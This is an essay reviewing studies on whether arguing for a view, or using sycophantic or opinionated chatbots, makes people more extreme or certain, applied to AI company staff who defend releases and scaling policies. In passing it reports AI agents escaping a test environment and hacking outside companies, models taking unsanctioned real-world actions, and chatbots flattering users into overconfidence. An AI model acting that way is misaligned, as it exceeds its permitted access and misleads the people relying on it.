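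*Insightful or Wishful* (2010) later tested lawyers, who are experienced advocates with a real interest in the outcome. They stated goals for their cases and estimated their chances of achieving them. Some also had to give reasons why they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration. The lawyers may have already thought of such reasons or had an answer ready for each one. In either case, asking company staff to list the risks of a release they are defending may do less than the experiments with general knowledge questions suggest.

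### Explaining an outcome as if it were true

Other experiments seem to contradict the finding that supporting reasons have no effect. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concluded that doing so makes them more confident that it is true. More recently, Tešić and Hahn described this effect as consistent across studies.

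In a 1978 study described by Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), some people imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election and others imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Ford victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Carter victory did. The experimenters chose which outcome each person imagined, so the difference between the groups did not come from anything the participants had learned about the candidates.

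Koehler proposes that people have to assume temporarily that something is true in order to explain it. This assumption changes how they see the question. They judge evidence by how well it fits the assumption, look for information that the assumption makes relevant, and pay less attention to other possibilities. Some of this remains when they later judge how likely the outcome is. An employee who describes how a release will succeed may become more confident of success because she has thought less about failure, without ever deciding that failure is unlikely.

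### Reasons people already had in mind

The two sets of results may be compatible, because the participants started from different positions. Koriat's participants had just chosen an answer and had presumably thought of reasons for it while choosing, so asking for a supporting reason only made them write down one they had already considered. In the explanation studies, the experimenter picked the outcome, so explaining it could bring up reasons that participants had not yet considered.

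To illustrate the difference, suppose a person starts at 50%, or odds of 1:1. Each independent supporting reason multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each contradicting reason divides them by 1.5.

| Starting point | What she adds | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons in mind | one supporting reason | 50% → 60% |
| Three supporting reasons in mind | writes one of them down | 77% → 77% |
| Three supporting reasons in mind | one contradicting reason | 77% → 69% |

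Blumenau offers a similar explanation for the results on policies. People's reasons may cause their attitudes, but if the same reasons come to mind whether or not anyone asks for them, writing them down should change little. For example, someone who has supported a higher minimum wage for years probably thinks of her reasons without being asked to list them.

The explanation is plausible, but the experimenters didn't check which reasons people had in mind before asking them to list any. It also fits some results less well. Crawford and Ruscio found that justifying beliefs strengthened them, and Tesser's students became more extreme about people they had already rated. But those students knew the people only from a few adjectives, so they may have started with few reasons in mind. Asking for many reasons could also hide an effect, if the difficulty of the task makes people trust their reasons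 less. An experimenter could test the explanation by having people list the reasons they have already considered, then asking some to repeat those and others to find new ones. If the explanation is right, only the people asked for new reasons should change their views.

If it is right, an employee who has thought about a release for months should not change her view much when she writes down why she supports it. But for a public defence, her manager might ask her to explain how the product will help rural hospitals next year, an outcome she has never considered. Once she has worked out how it could happen, she may think it more likely and raise her forecast for the whole release.

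## Self-written arguments compared with supplied and AI-drafted ones

An employee who has to explain how a product will help rural hospitals might use talking points from her manager, or ask a chatbot for a draft and change a few words. She would then be defending her own view with arguments she did not come up with.

Having a chatbot draft the arguments might change a person's view more than writing them herself would. The chatbot can list more arguments for her side than she could think of, and she avoids a struggle that might make her doubt her case. But it might also change her view less. If people infer their attitudes from what they freely say, she can learn little about hers from words she didn't choose. And if people value arguments because they worked hard on them, she has less reason to value these.

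### Improvised talks and supplied outlines

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving short talks from prepared outlines while others listened. The talks argued for predictions that differed from the students' own, for example about how many cinemas would survive competition from television. On two of the three topics, speakers moved further toward the prediction than listeners did. On the third topic they did not, and they seemed to have added less of their own material to the outline. Two years later, Janis and King compared students who read a script aloud with students who read it silently and then improvised a talk. The improvisers changed their opinions more, which suggests that the effect depends on more than saying the words aloud.

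In 1968 Greenwald and Albert assigned students to argue for either general or specialised university education and then showed them another student's arguments for the opposite side. Students remembered their own arguments better and thought them more original. However, their own arguments also supported their assigned side, so both results may be due to the side they argued for rather than to having written the arguments themselves.

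Miller and Wozniak tried to separate the effect of producing arguments from the effect of writing them down. Sixty students heard a short lecture and a 35-minute recording about why subliminal messages don't work, then wrote for half an hour. One group presented the arguments against subliminal persuasion that they found most effective, a second outlined the arguments they had just heard, and a third wrote about extrasensory perception. The table shows their later answers on six-point scales, where lower numbers mean less belief in subliminal messages or less interest in buying self-help tapes that use them.

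| What students wrote | Belief right afterwards | Belief nine weeks later | Interest in buying tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arguments they found most effective | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| An outline of the supplied arguments | 2.65 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| An essay on another topic | 2.95 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

Students who outlined the supplied arguments wrote the most (284 words on average, against 256 in the first group), but outlining had no detectable effect on their beliefs. Right after writing, the first two groups differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, though with about 20 students in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.3. Students' interest in the tapes is a useful check because they reported it weeks later, in what looked like a survey from the campus bookstore.

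Miller and Wozniak call the first group's task self-generation, but these students could take their arguments from the lecture and the recording. They may have persuaded themselves by choosing arguments they found convincing, without inventing any. An employee who picks three points from a chatbot's list of ten makes a similar choice.

Baldwin, Rothman and Vander Weg (2013), in *Examining Causal Components and a Mediating Process Underlying Self-Generated Health Arguments*, tested this possibility more directly. In their first experiment, 76 students wrote or read arguments for regular exercise. Students rated arguments more highly when they had written them (a standardized effect of 0.63), and this partly explained their more favourable attitudes to exercise. In the second experiment, 107 daily smokers wrote or read arguments for quitting, and the experimenters also varied whether the arguments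 matched each smoker's concerns. People seemed to rate their own arguments highly because the arguments matched their concerns, not because they had written them. A smoker who worries about money may therefore find an argument about the cost of cigarettes just as good when someone else writes it.

Only Baldwin and colleagues' experiments come close to proattitudinal advocacy, because most students presumably already thought exercise was good for them and many smokers already want to quit. Janis and King chose positions their students did not hold, and Greenwald and Albert assigned sides regardless of what students thought. Miller and Wozniak picked their topic because belief in such phenomena was common among students, and they suggested repeating the comparison with people arguing for their own view.

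Preparing to argue for the other side may get people to consider its arguments fairly for the first time. An advocate who improvises a case for her own side doesn't get this benefit, so the advantage of improvising could be smaller for her. The advantage may also depend on how much she cares about the issue. *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* reports an experiment in which improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure did only when the issue was important.

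Studies don't always find an advantage for self-produced arguments, either. For *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, Loman, de Vries and colleagues (2019) put up posters in a laboratory fitted out as a bar. One poster asked people why they had to drink less alcohol, so that they would think of their own reasons, and the other told them to drink less. Neither poster reduced how much beer the 149 participants drank. This is a weak test, since 44% of those in a room with a poster didn't recall seeing one, but Loman and colleagues also warn that most earlier studies of such messages were too small to be conclusive.

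### Drafts that people accept as their own

A chatbot's draft should have little effect through self-perception if its user thinks of it as somebody else's text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, provide evidence that users often don't think of it that way. They asked 1,501 people in the UK to write a paragraph on each of three political proposals. A chatbot then wrote another paragraph based on the person's numerical rating, bullet points or finished text. People could edit the chatbot's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

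The drafts also made their users sound surer than they had sounded on their own. Readers who didn't know where the paragraphs came from rated people who had used a chatbot as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100. Apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for people whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unconfident, and by about 3 points for those who already sounded very confident. A chatbot's draft is therefore likely to make a half-convinced employee sound much more convinced than she is.

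In a second study with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some that chatbots tend to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those writers edited the drafts no more often than the others and were about as likely to prefer the chatbot's version. In a third study, the researchers selected drafts that stayed closer to the writer's own position, which roughly halved the exaggeration. But people then preferred the chatbot's version less often (49% of the time instead of 59%), probably because it also sounded less clear and confident.

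An employee who accepts such a draft defends a position slightly stronger than her own, as in Fazio, Zanna and Cooper's experiment. Röttger and colleagues studied how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own attitudes changed, but a rough calculation suggests that a single draft would have little effect. A difference of 4.5 points out of 100 corresponds to at most 0.27 points on a scale from -3 to +3. If the employee gave the text a weight of 0.3 as evidence of her own views, her attitude would shift by 0.08 points. If people's scores varied as much as in the Melbourne studies, an experimenter would need about 3,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

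In interviews reported in *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who had written with an opinionated assistant generally felt in control, even when they accepted its suggestions. They were more likely to feel that the text wasn't theirs if the assistant didn't match their opinions or style. Someone who asks for help in defending her own view should seldom feel this way, so the feeling probably limits attitude change less in proattitudinal advocates than in others.

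### Writing assistants that favour one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether writing with an AI model changes the writer's own attitude. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text for or against social media. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

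*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help, others received AI suggestions in favour of testing as they typed, and a third group read a list of the AI model's arguments before they started. People who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. Reading the list had a smaller effect.

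All three groups wrote their own essays, so this compares two ways of supplying arguments. It suggests that arguments have more influence when people see them while writing. Writers may build on a suggestion that they would have forgotten if they had read it ten minutes earlier. But people who saw the suggestions may also have read them more carefully than others read the list, or seen more arguments.

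About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. The shift therefore didn't require accepting the assistant's text, although its suggestions could still have influenced what people wrote themselves. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, this group is hard to compare with those who wrote alone. If those who refused were mainly opponents of testing, the comparison would understate the shift.

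In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured 1,097 people's attitudes weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the AI assistant again moved toward the side it favoured, while people who wrote without it did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or explaining it afterwards made no detectable difference. Most people thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

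These assistants favoured the same side whatever the writer thought, so the average shift, like the gap between the debaters, combines supporters and opponents. Researchers could use the second experiment's earlier measurements to analyse supporters separately. Without that analysis, the results show that supplied arguments can change a writer's attitude, but not that they make someone who already agrees more extreme.

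### Agreeable chatbots

Chatbots usually adapt to their users rather than favour a fixed side. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters people or tends to support what they already think.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. In the first, participants discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to support their view, or one told to question it (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). A control group, which the Melbourne studies lacked, chatted about cats and dogs.

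*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a supportive chatbot raised the extremity of people's views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. A chatbot that questioned people's views reduced extremity by 2.28 points, and an ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase it.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues told some chatbots to provide facts and others only to agree or disagree. When the chatbots provided facts, people who had talked to a supportive one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked to a critical one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ significantly. So one-sided information seems to matter more than approval, although approval made the conversations more enjoyable. One would expect this result if a chatbot affects people by doing a biased search for arguments on their behalf.

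Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something different across a much wider range of questions. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support an economic policy. They first said which way they were leaning. Before making some of the decisions, they then talked for about three minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. They made the other decisions without talking to a chatbot.

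| | Considerations that supported the person's leaning | Change in the gap between opposed leanings, compared with no chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | -0.22 standard deviations |
| More agreeable chatbot | 77% | -0.03 (could be chance) |

The ordinary chatbot gave people more reasons for their side than against it, yet it brought the two sides' decisions closer together. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that such a chatbot would push the sides apart. The more agreeable chatbot removed most of the moderating effect, so agreeableness does push toward polarization, but even that chatbot did not make people more extreme than having no conversation did.

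Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people are more likely to have overlooked points against their leaning, so those points have more effect when a chatbot mentions them. Suppose someone is 70% confident that a release is right, and she reads six points for it and four against. If she already knew five of the six but only one of the four, she has learned one new reason for the release and three against it. If each new reason multiplies or divides her odds by 1.2, her confidence should fall to about 62%, even though most of what she read supported her view.

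As with the imbalance in a debater's list, she can learn very little from the six-to-four split itself, because the chatbot would probably have given her more reasons for delay if she had said she was leaning that way.

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people made more moderate decisions but were surer that they had made the right choice, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. The Melbourne studies found a similar pattern, but here the comparison with people who had no conversation shows that the chatbot caused the increase in certainty. People were surer of their final decision, but there was no sign that they became more confident that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured.

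Some of this extra certainty was justified, because errors on questions with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. The more agreeable chatbot increased certainty further but apparently reduced errors less, which suggests that part of the increase came from reassurance rather than better information. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this risk in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. If a chatbot keeps offering someone examples that fit the rule she has in mind, she can become surer of that rule without getting closer to the real one.

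In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments on disputes between people, with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with an agreeable chatbot left people more convinced that they were in the right than a conversation with a chatbot that avoided agreeing. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that part of this difference may come from the second chatbot making people doubt themselves.

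The results on extremity may differ because the studies used different topics. People already know many of the arguments about gun control, so a chatbot that repeats one side's facts can raise few objections they have overlooked, and a supportive chatbot is instructed not to look for any. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had more to learn because most of the decisions were new to them. A release decision is partly familiar and partly new. The employee has known the main arguments for months, but may never have considered what happens if a hospital loses its internet connection.

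The data favour the prediction that supplied arguments work at least partly because of what they contain, and give little support to the idea that people discount a chatbot's text because they did not write it. The support is clearer for certainty than for extremity. Ordinary chatbots have made people more certain without making them more extreme, and Rathje and colleagues found an increase in extremity only when the chatbot was instructed to take the user's side. People who ask a chatbot to draft a defence of their view give it a similar instruction, so the results for the supportive chatbot are the better guide to the effects of drafting, though participants in these experiments were having a conversation and had no text to defend afterwards.

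### A chatbot that argues back

An employee could also use a chatbot as a critic to practice arguing against. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue about a political issue such as postal voting or oil and gas drilling. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot that took the opposing side. In half the conditions people argued for their own view, and in the other half they argued against it. The chatbot either debated to win or looked for common ground, and some people could earn a small bonus. The other 58 wrote an essay alone, either for or against their own view.

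People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further toward the other side than people who defended it in an essay (standardized effect 0.43). They also moved further than people who argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it (0.20). Whether the chatbot was combative or cooperative made no significant difference for people defending their own view.

The first result is imprecise because so few people wrote essays. Its reported significance level implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and Zhu and colleagues did not adjust for the many comparisons they made. The comparison also does not show how writing an essay changed the writers' own views. They could have become slightly more extreme, stayed the same or moderated less than the people who had a dialogue. Certainty was not one of the outcomes, so people who moderated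 their views in dialogue with the chatbot may still have become surer of the position they ended up with.

The chatbot in this experiment supplied about a quarter of an hour of opposing arguments rather than helping anyone write a case, and Zhu and colleagues think that these arguments persuaded people. The tournament debaters heard opposing arguments for longer, yet the gap between the sides did not close significantly. But they had human opponents and a contest to win, while most of Zhu's participants had little reason to defend their views. Employees preparing for a hostile interview may be more like the debaters and use the chatbot's objections mainly to work out answers.

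None of these studies compared both the extremity and the certainty of people who wrote a defence of their own view with those of people who edited a chatbot's defence of it. An experiment could randomly assign supporters of a policy to write alone, choose points from a chatbot's list, edit a chatbot's complete draft or do something unrelated. If attitude change depends on choosing arguments, as Miller and Wozniak's results suggest, the first two groups should change most. If it depends more on the supply of arguments, people who start with few reasons of their own should change most when they work from the list or the draft.

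## AI company staff who defend release and scaling decisions

The employee who is 70% in favour of a release is fictional. Applying the experiments to real AI company staff assumes that most people who publicly defend a release, or a decision to train more capable models, already partly agree with it. This is plausible, because people choose where to work and companies have little reason to ask their harshest critics on staff to write announcements. But nobody appears to have published a survey asking staff whether they support particular releases, or comparing staff who defend releases in public with those who stay quiet.

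### What staff think of the risks

The closest substitute is a set of interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 25 leading researchers they interviewed from AI companies and universities, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe risks. Some of the 25 worked at universities, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. A researcher can also consider automated research very dangerous and still support her company's next release, for example because she thinks that model is safe enough.

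Some staff publicly describe the risks in much stronger terms than their employers' announcements do. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. So even senior staff may not fully agree with what their company is doing.

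Staff agreement also varies from one decision to another. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on its use of their AI systems. Some signatories may well have supported every consumer release that year.

Evidence on why staff joined AI companies is mostly anecdotal. When Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, one critic said people had made career decisions based on the earlier version. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the revision, replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specific examples. Anyone who joined because of the old policy would have agreed with the company at first but might have opposed the decision to weaken it.

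### A letter that supporters of scaling could sign

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown becomes necessary.

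On the day of publication, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of 1,134 signatories, which included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Nearly half the people on the first list worked for Anthropic, and all of them chose to sign, so they can't represent AI company staff in general. But they do show that many staff are willing to support preparations for slowing down.

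The letter is weak evidence that employees who signed it oppose current releases, since someone could strongly support the next release and also want the industry to be able to slow down later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

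The signatories' comments differ considerably, which suggests that people who signed the same statement may disagree about most practical decisions. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

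Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and writing one is also proattitudinal advocacy. If arguing for a release makes its supporters more certain, arguing for the tools to slow down should make their supporters more certain too. A study of self-persuasion in AI companies would have as much reason to include these seventy as to include people who defend releases.

Events can also change what advocates say in public. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a leading proponent of accelerating AI. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and later said the world may have to pace AI development. Years of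 advocacy evidently do not prevent such statements, whatever their effect on a person's attitude.

### Two defences of a weaker scaling policy

A responsible scaling policy is a company's public plan for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. Many people understood Anthropic's original policy as a promise to pause if a model became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if other companies did not.

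According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky defended the change in a long post. He had helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, so his earlier public statements are an unusually good baseline to compare the post with.

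| When | What Karnofsky had said |
|---|---|
| 2023 | If it were up to him, the world would pause AI now, but he was less certain that a partial pause would be good |
| 2023 | Scaling policies could create wide agreement on pausing under certain conditions |
| 2023 | The first scaling policies were a "V1", and companies often revise their own policies quickly |
| Later, before the change | Companies should delay AI development if necessary, but could include an escape clause in case less careful rivals were close to building more capable models |
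| February 2026 | The revision corrected design flaws, and political will to slow AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped for |

His stated view of what the world should do may have stayed much the same while his forecast of what governments would do changed. He was already unsure about a partial pause in 2023, and in 2026 he wrote that the situation might be different if there were strong political will to slow AI down. The first and last rows alone are therefore not enough to conclude that he changed his mind about pausing.

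In 2026 Karnofsky also said he had always thought of the original policy as a first version. People can misremember their earlier views, as they did in Bem and McConnell's experiment, but Karnofsky's 2023 comment supports his recollection. That comment doesn't settle what other staff had promised, and one critic said that Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

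Hubinger also defended version 3.0 in the discussion that followed. He said his 2023 case for scaling policies had depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, so he thought the old strategy no longer worked. He described the new policy as relying on transparency instead.

Seven months later, Hubinger made his public warning about extinction. A person can consistently defend a policy as the best one available and warn that the company lacks a plan for superintelligence. But after defending the policy in public, he did not start to sound more like the company's press office.

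### What the mechanisms predict for someone writing such a defence

If an employee writes a post like Karnofsky's that answers a long series of critics' questions, the mechanisms predict different changes in her view. Public statements alone can't show whether any of these changes happened to Karnofsky or Hubinger.

If the post goes slightly further than her own view but stays within her latitude of acceptance, self-perception theory predicts that she will move toward what she wrote. She should move less if she includes her reservations. Karnofsky, for example, wrote in his post that society can't leave the matter to the companies. A writer who says this has some evidence that she is not an uncritical supporter. The risk may be greater in the following weeks, when she repeats the argument in interviews and leaves out the reservations, as Downing's students tended to do when they repeated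 their views aloud.

Trying to convince critics should shift a supporter's view further. Karnofsky's questions included how sure he was that a voluntary industry-wide pause could not happen, and whether the change would make ambitious regulation less likely. According to Briñol and colleagues' explanation, a supporter who works hard to answer such questions will think better of her arguments than one who only has to convince herself. But if she gets stuck on a question, the self-validation hypothesis predicts that she will lose confidence.

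Biased argument search should mainly affect her forecasts. She might look harder for signs that competitors would never pause than for signs that they might, and treat what she found as a fair sample. Answering objections may not prevent this if she picks only the ones she can answer. The debaters on the two sides differed in their factual beliefs by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they probably had more to discover in their 15 minutes than someone who has worked on a policy for years.

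She may also become surer of the policy without supporting it any more strongly, and this could still affect later decisions. Suppose she starts out 70% sure that the new policy is better than the old one, or odds of 7 to 3. To bring her down to 50%, new evidence would have to be 2.3 times as likely if the old policy is better as it would be if the new one is better. If writing the post makes her 85% sure, it would have to be 5.7 times as likely, although she would give the same answer as before when asked how much she supports the policy.

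The wording of a post is a poor measure of how the writer's view has changed. Public statements usually sound more definite than private ones, and a chatbot's draft can make its user sound more certain than she is.

### Other reasons defenders may seem convinced

Staff may support a release because they know things that outsiders don't, such as internal test results. Their confidence could then be justified, and attributing it to their own advocacy would be a mistake. But what staff know does not always reflect well on the company. Fortune (2026) reports that models under internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, which had alarmed many researchers at the companies. Inside knowledge also can't explain why one employee defends a release more strongly than a colleague who has seen the same tests.

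Hiring and resignations can make a workforce more supportive without changing anyone's mind. If six people on a team of ten rate a release +2 and the other four rate it -1, the average is +0.8. If two of the four opponents leave, the average rises to +1.25. A researcher who surveyed the team before and after a public campaign for the release, without tracking individuals, could mistake this increase for polarization. Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee but had left by September, so a later survey of Anthropic's staff would miss at least one critic.

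Employees may also have financial reasons to defend their company. Axios reported in September that Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Staff who own shares benefit from the company's success whether or not they argue for it. Self-perception theory predicts that speaking publicly will affect their attitudes less if they see this financial interest as a reason for what they say.

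### Who volunteers to speak

People who are sure of their views may be more likely to defend them. If so, staff who defend decisions publicly will seem more certain than their colleagues even if speaking has no effect on their certainty.

In *Attitude Certainty and Attitudinal Advocacy*, Cheatham and Tormala (2015) ran four studies that divided certainty into clarity, which is how sure a person is of what her attitude is, and correctness, which is how sure she is that it is the right one to have. Both affected whether people intended to share their views, but only correctness had an important effect on whether they intended to persuade others. An employee who knows exactly what she thinks of a release, but suspects that reasonable people could disagree, might therefore mention her view to friends without trying to change theirs.

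People who are sure of their views do not always speak up, however. The five studies in *Belief in the immutability of attitudes both increases and decreases advocacy* (2016) found that people who believed attitudes rarely change were surer of their own, which made them more willing to advocate, but also expected others to be hard to persuade, which made them less willing. An employee who thinks the company's critics will never change their minds may leave the arguing to a less certain colleague.

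Doubt can also lead people to advocate more. David Gal and Derek Rucker tested this in three experiments, reported in *When in Doubt, Shout!* (2010). They took the idea from Leon Festinger's study of a religious group that expected a flood and sought publicity only after it failed to come. Yong (2010) describes the experiments in *When in doubt, shout*.

In the first, 88 students wrote down their views on testing consumer goods on animals. Half used their non-dominant hand, which made them less confident in their views. These students then wrote significantly longer messages than the others when trying to persuade someone else. The difference disappeared among students who had first affirmed their identity by listing their favourite books, cities and other things.

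In the second study, 151 people recalled times when they had felt either certain or doubtful, and then imagined persuading someone to adopt their diet. Those who recalled doubt wrote more and spent longer writing, but only if their diet was important to them. In the third study, 106 students who preferred Macs to PCs imagined persuading a PC user. Doubt increased their effort only when they thought the PC user was open-minded.

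Two different ways of lowering confidence produced similar results, which makes it less likely that the results came from some peculiar effect of writing with the wrong hand. However, the experiments were small. If the third divided its participants equally among the four combinations of confidence and audience, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect among those with an open-minded audience only if the standardized effect was about 0.8 or larger. Experiments of that size are even worse at showing that an effect occurs in one condition but not in another, which was an important part of the results. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The experiments also show only that doubt increased effort, not that the effort restored people's confidence.

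*Attitude certainty and attitudinal advocacy* (Cheatham, 2017) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. In three studies, people advocated least when they were moderately certain, somewhat more when they were uncertain, and most when they were highly certain, which gives a J-shaped curve.

To see how much such a pattern could distort a comparison between staff who speak and staff who don't, suppose 1,000 employees at a made-up company support a release and rate their certainty on a 9-point scale.

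| Certainty | Employees | Share who defend the release publicly | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| 5 | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| 8 | 300 | 20% | 60 |

The 92 defenders have an average certainty of 6.7, compared with 5.4 for the other 908. This 1.3-point difference exists before anyone has spoken, and it is larger than any rise in certainty in the Melbourne studies.

Measuring only the defenders, before and after they speak, would avoid this problem but create another. Some may volunteer because an incident has just shaken their confidence. If an employee's certainty is normally 7, falls to 5 after bad news, and returns to 7 within a week, the defence she wrote in between will seem to have raised it. This is regression to the mean again, but here it raises certainty. It would lower certainty among defenders who volunteer when they feel unusually sure.

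### Staff views before and after they speak

No one appears to have measured AI company staff's views before and after they publicly defended a decision. The claim that such advocacy makes staff more extreme or more certain is therefore an inference from studies of students, debaters and online participants. The inference is weaker for extremity than for certainty, which rose in the Melbourne studies, though these had no control group. Participants in the experiments also wrote for only minutes or debated for an hour, whereas staff may represent their employer for months.

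A company, or preferably several together, could test this directly. Before a release, researchers would ask staff how much they support it, how sure they are, how likely they think particular problems are, and how many weeks of delay they would accept for further safety tests. The researchers would then randomly assign supporters who are willing to defend the release either to write and publish a defence now or to wait. They would ask everyone the same questions the next day and a few months later. Both groups would consist of willing defenders, so confidence or doubt about speaking out could not explain a difference between them.

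If the true effect were a quarter of a standard deviation, such a study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it from the second answers alone. Adjusting for the first answers would reduce this to about 90 in each group, if first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8 among people who did not write. Researchers would also have to persuade staff that their employer would never see individual answers. Of the first 1,134 people to sign the July letter, 267 did so anonymously, even though their own chief executives and chief scientists had supported it.
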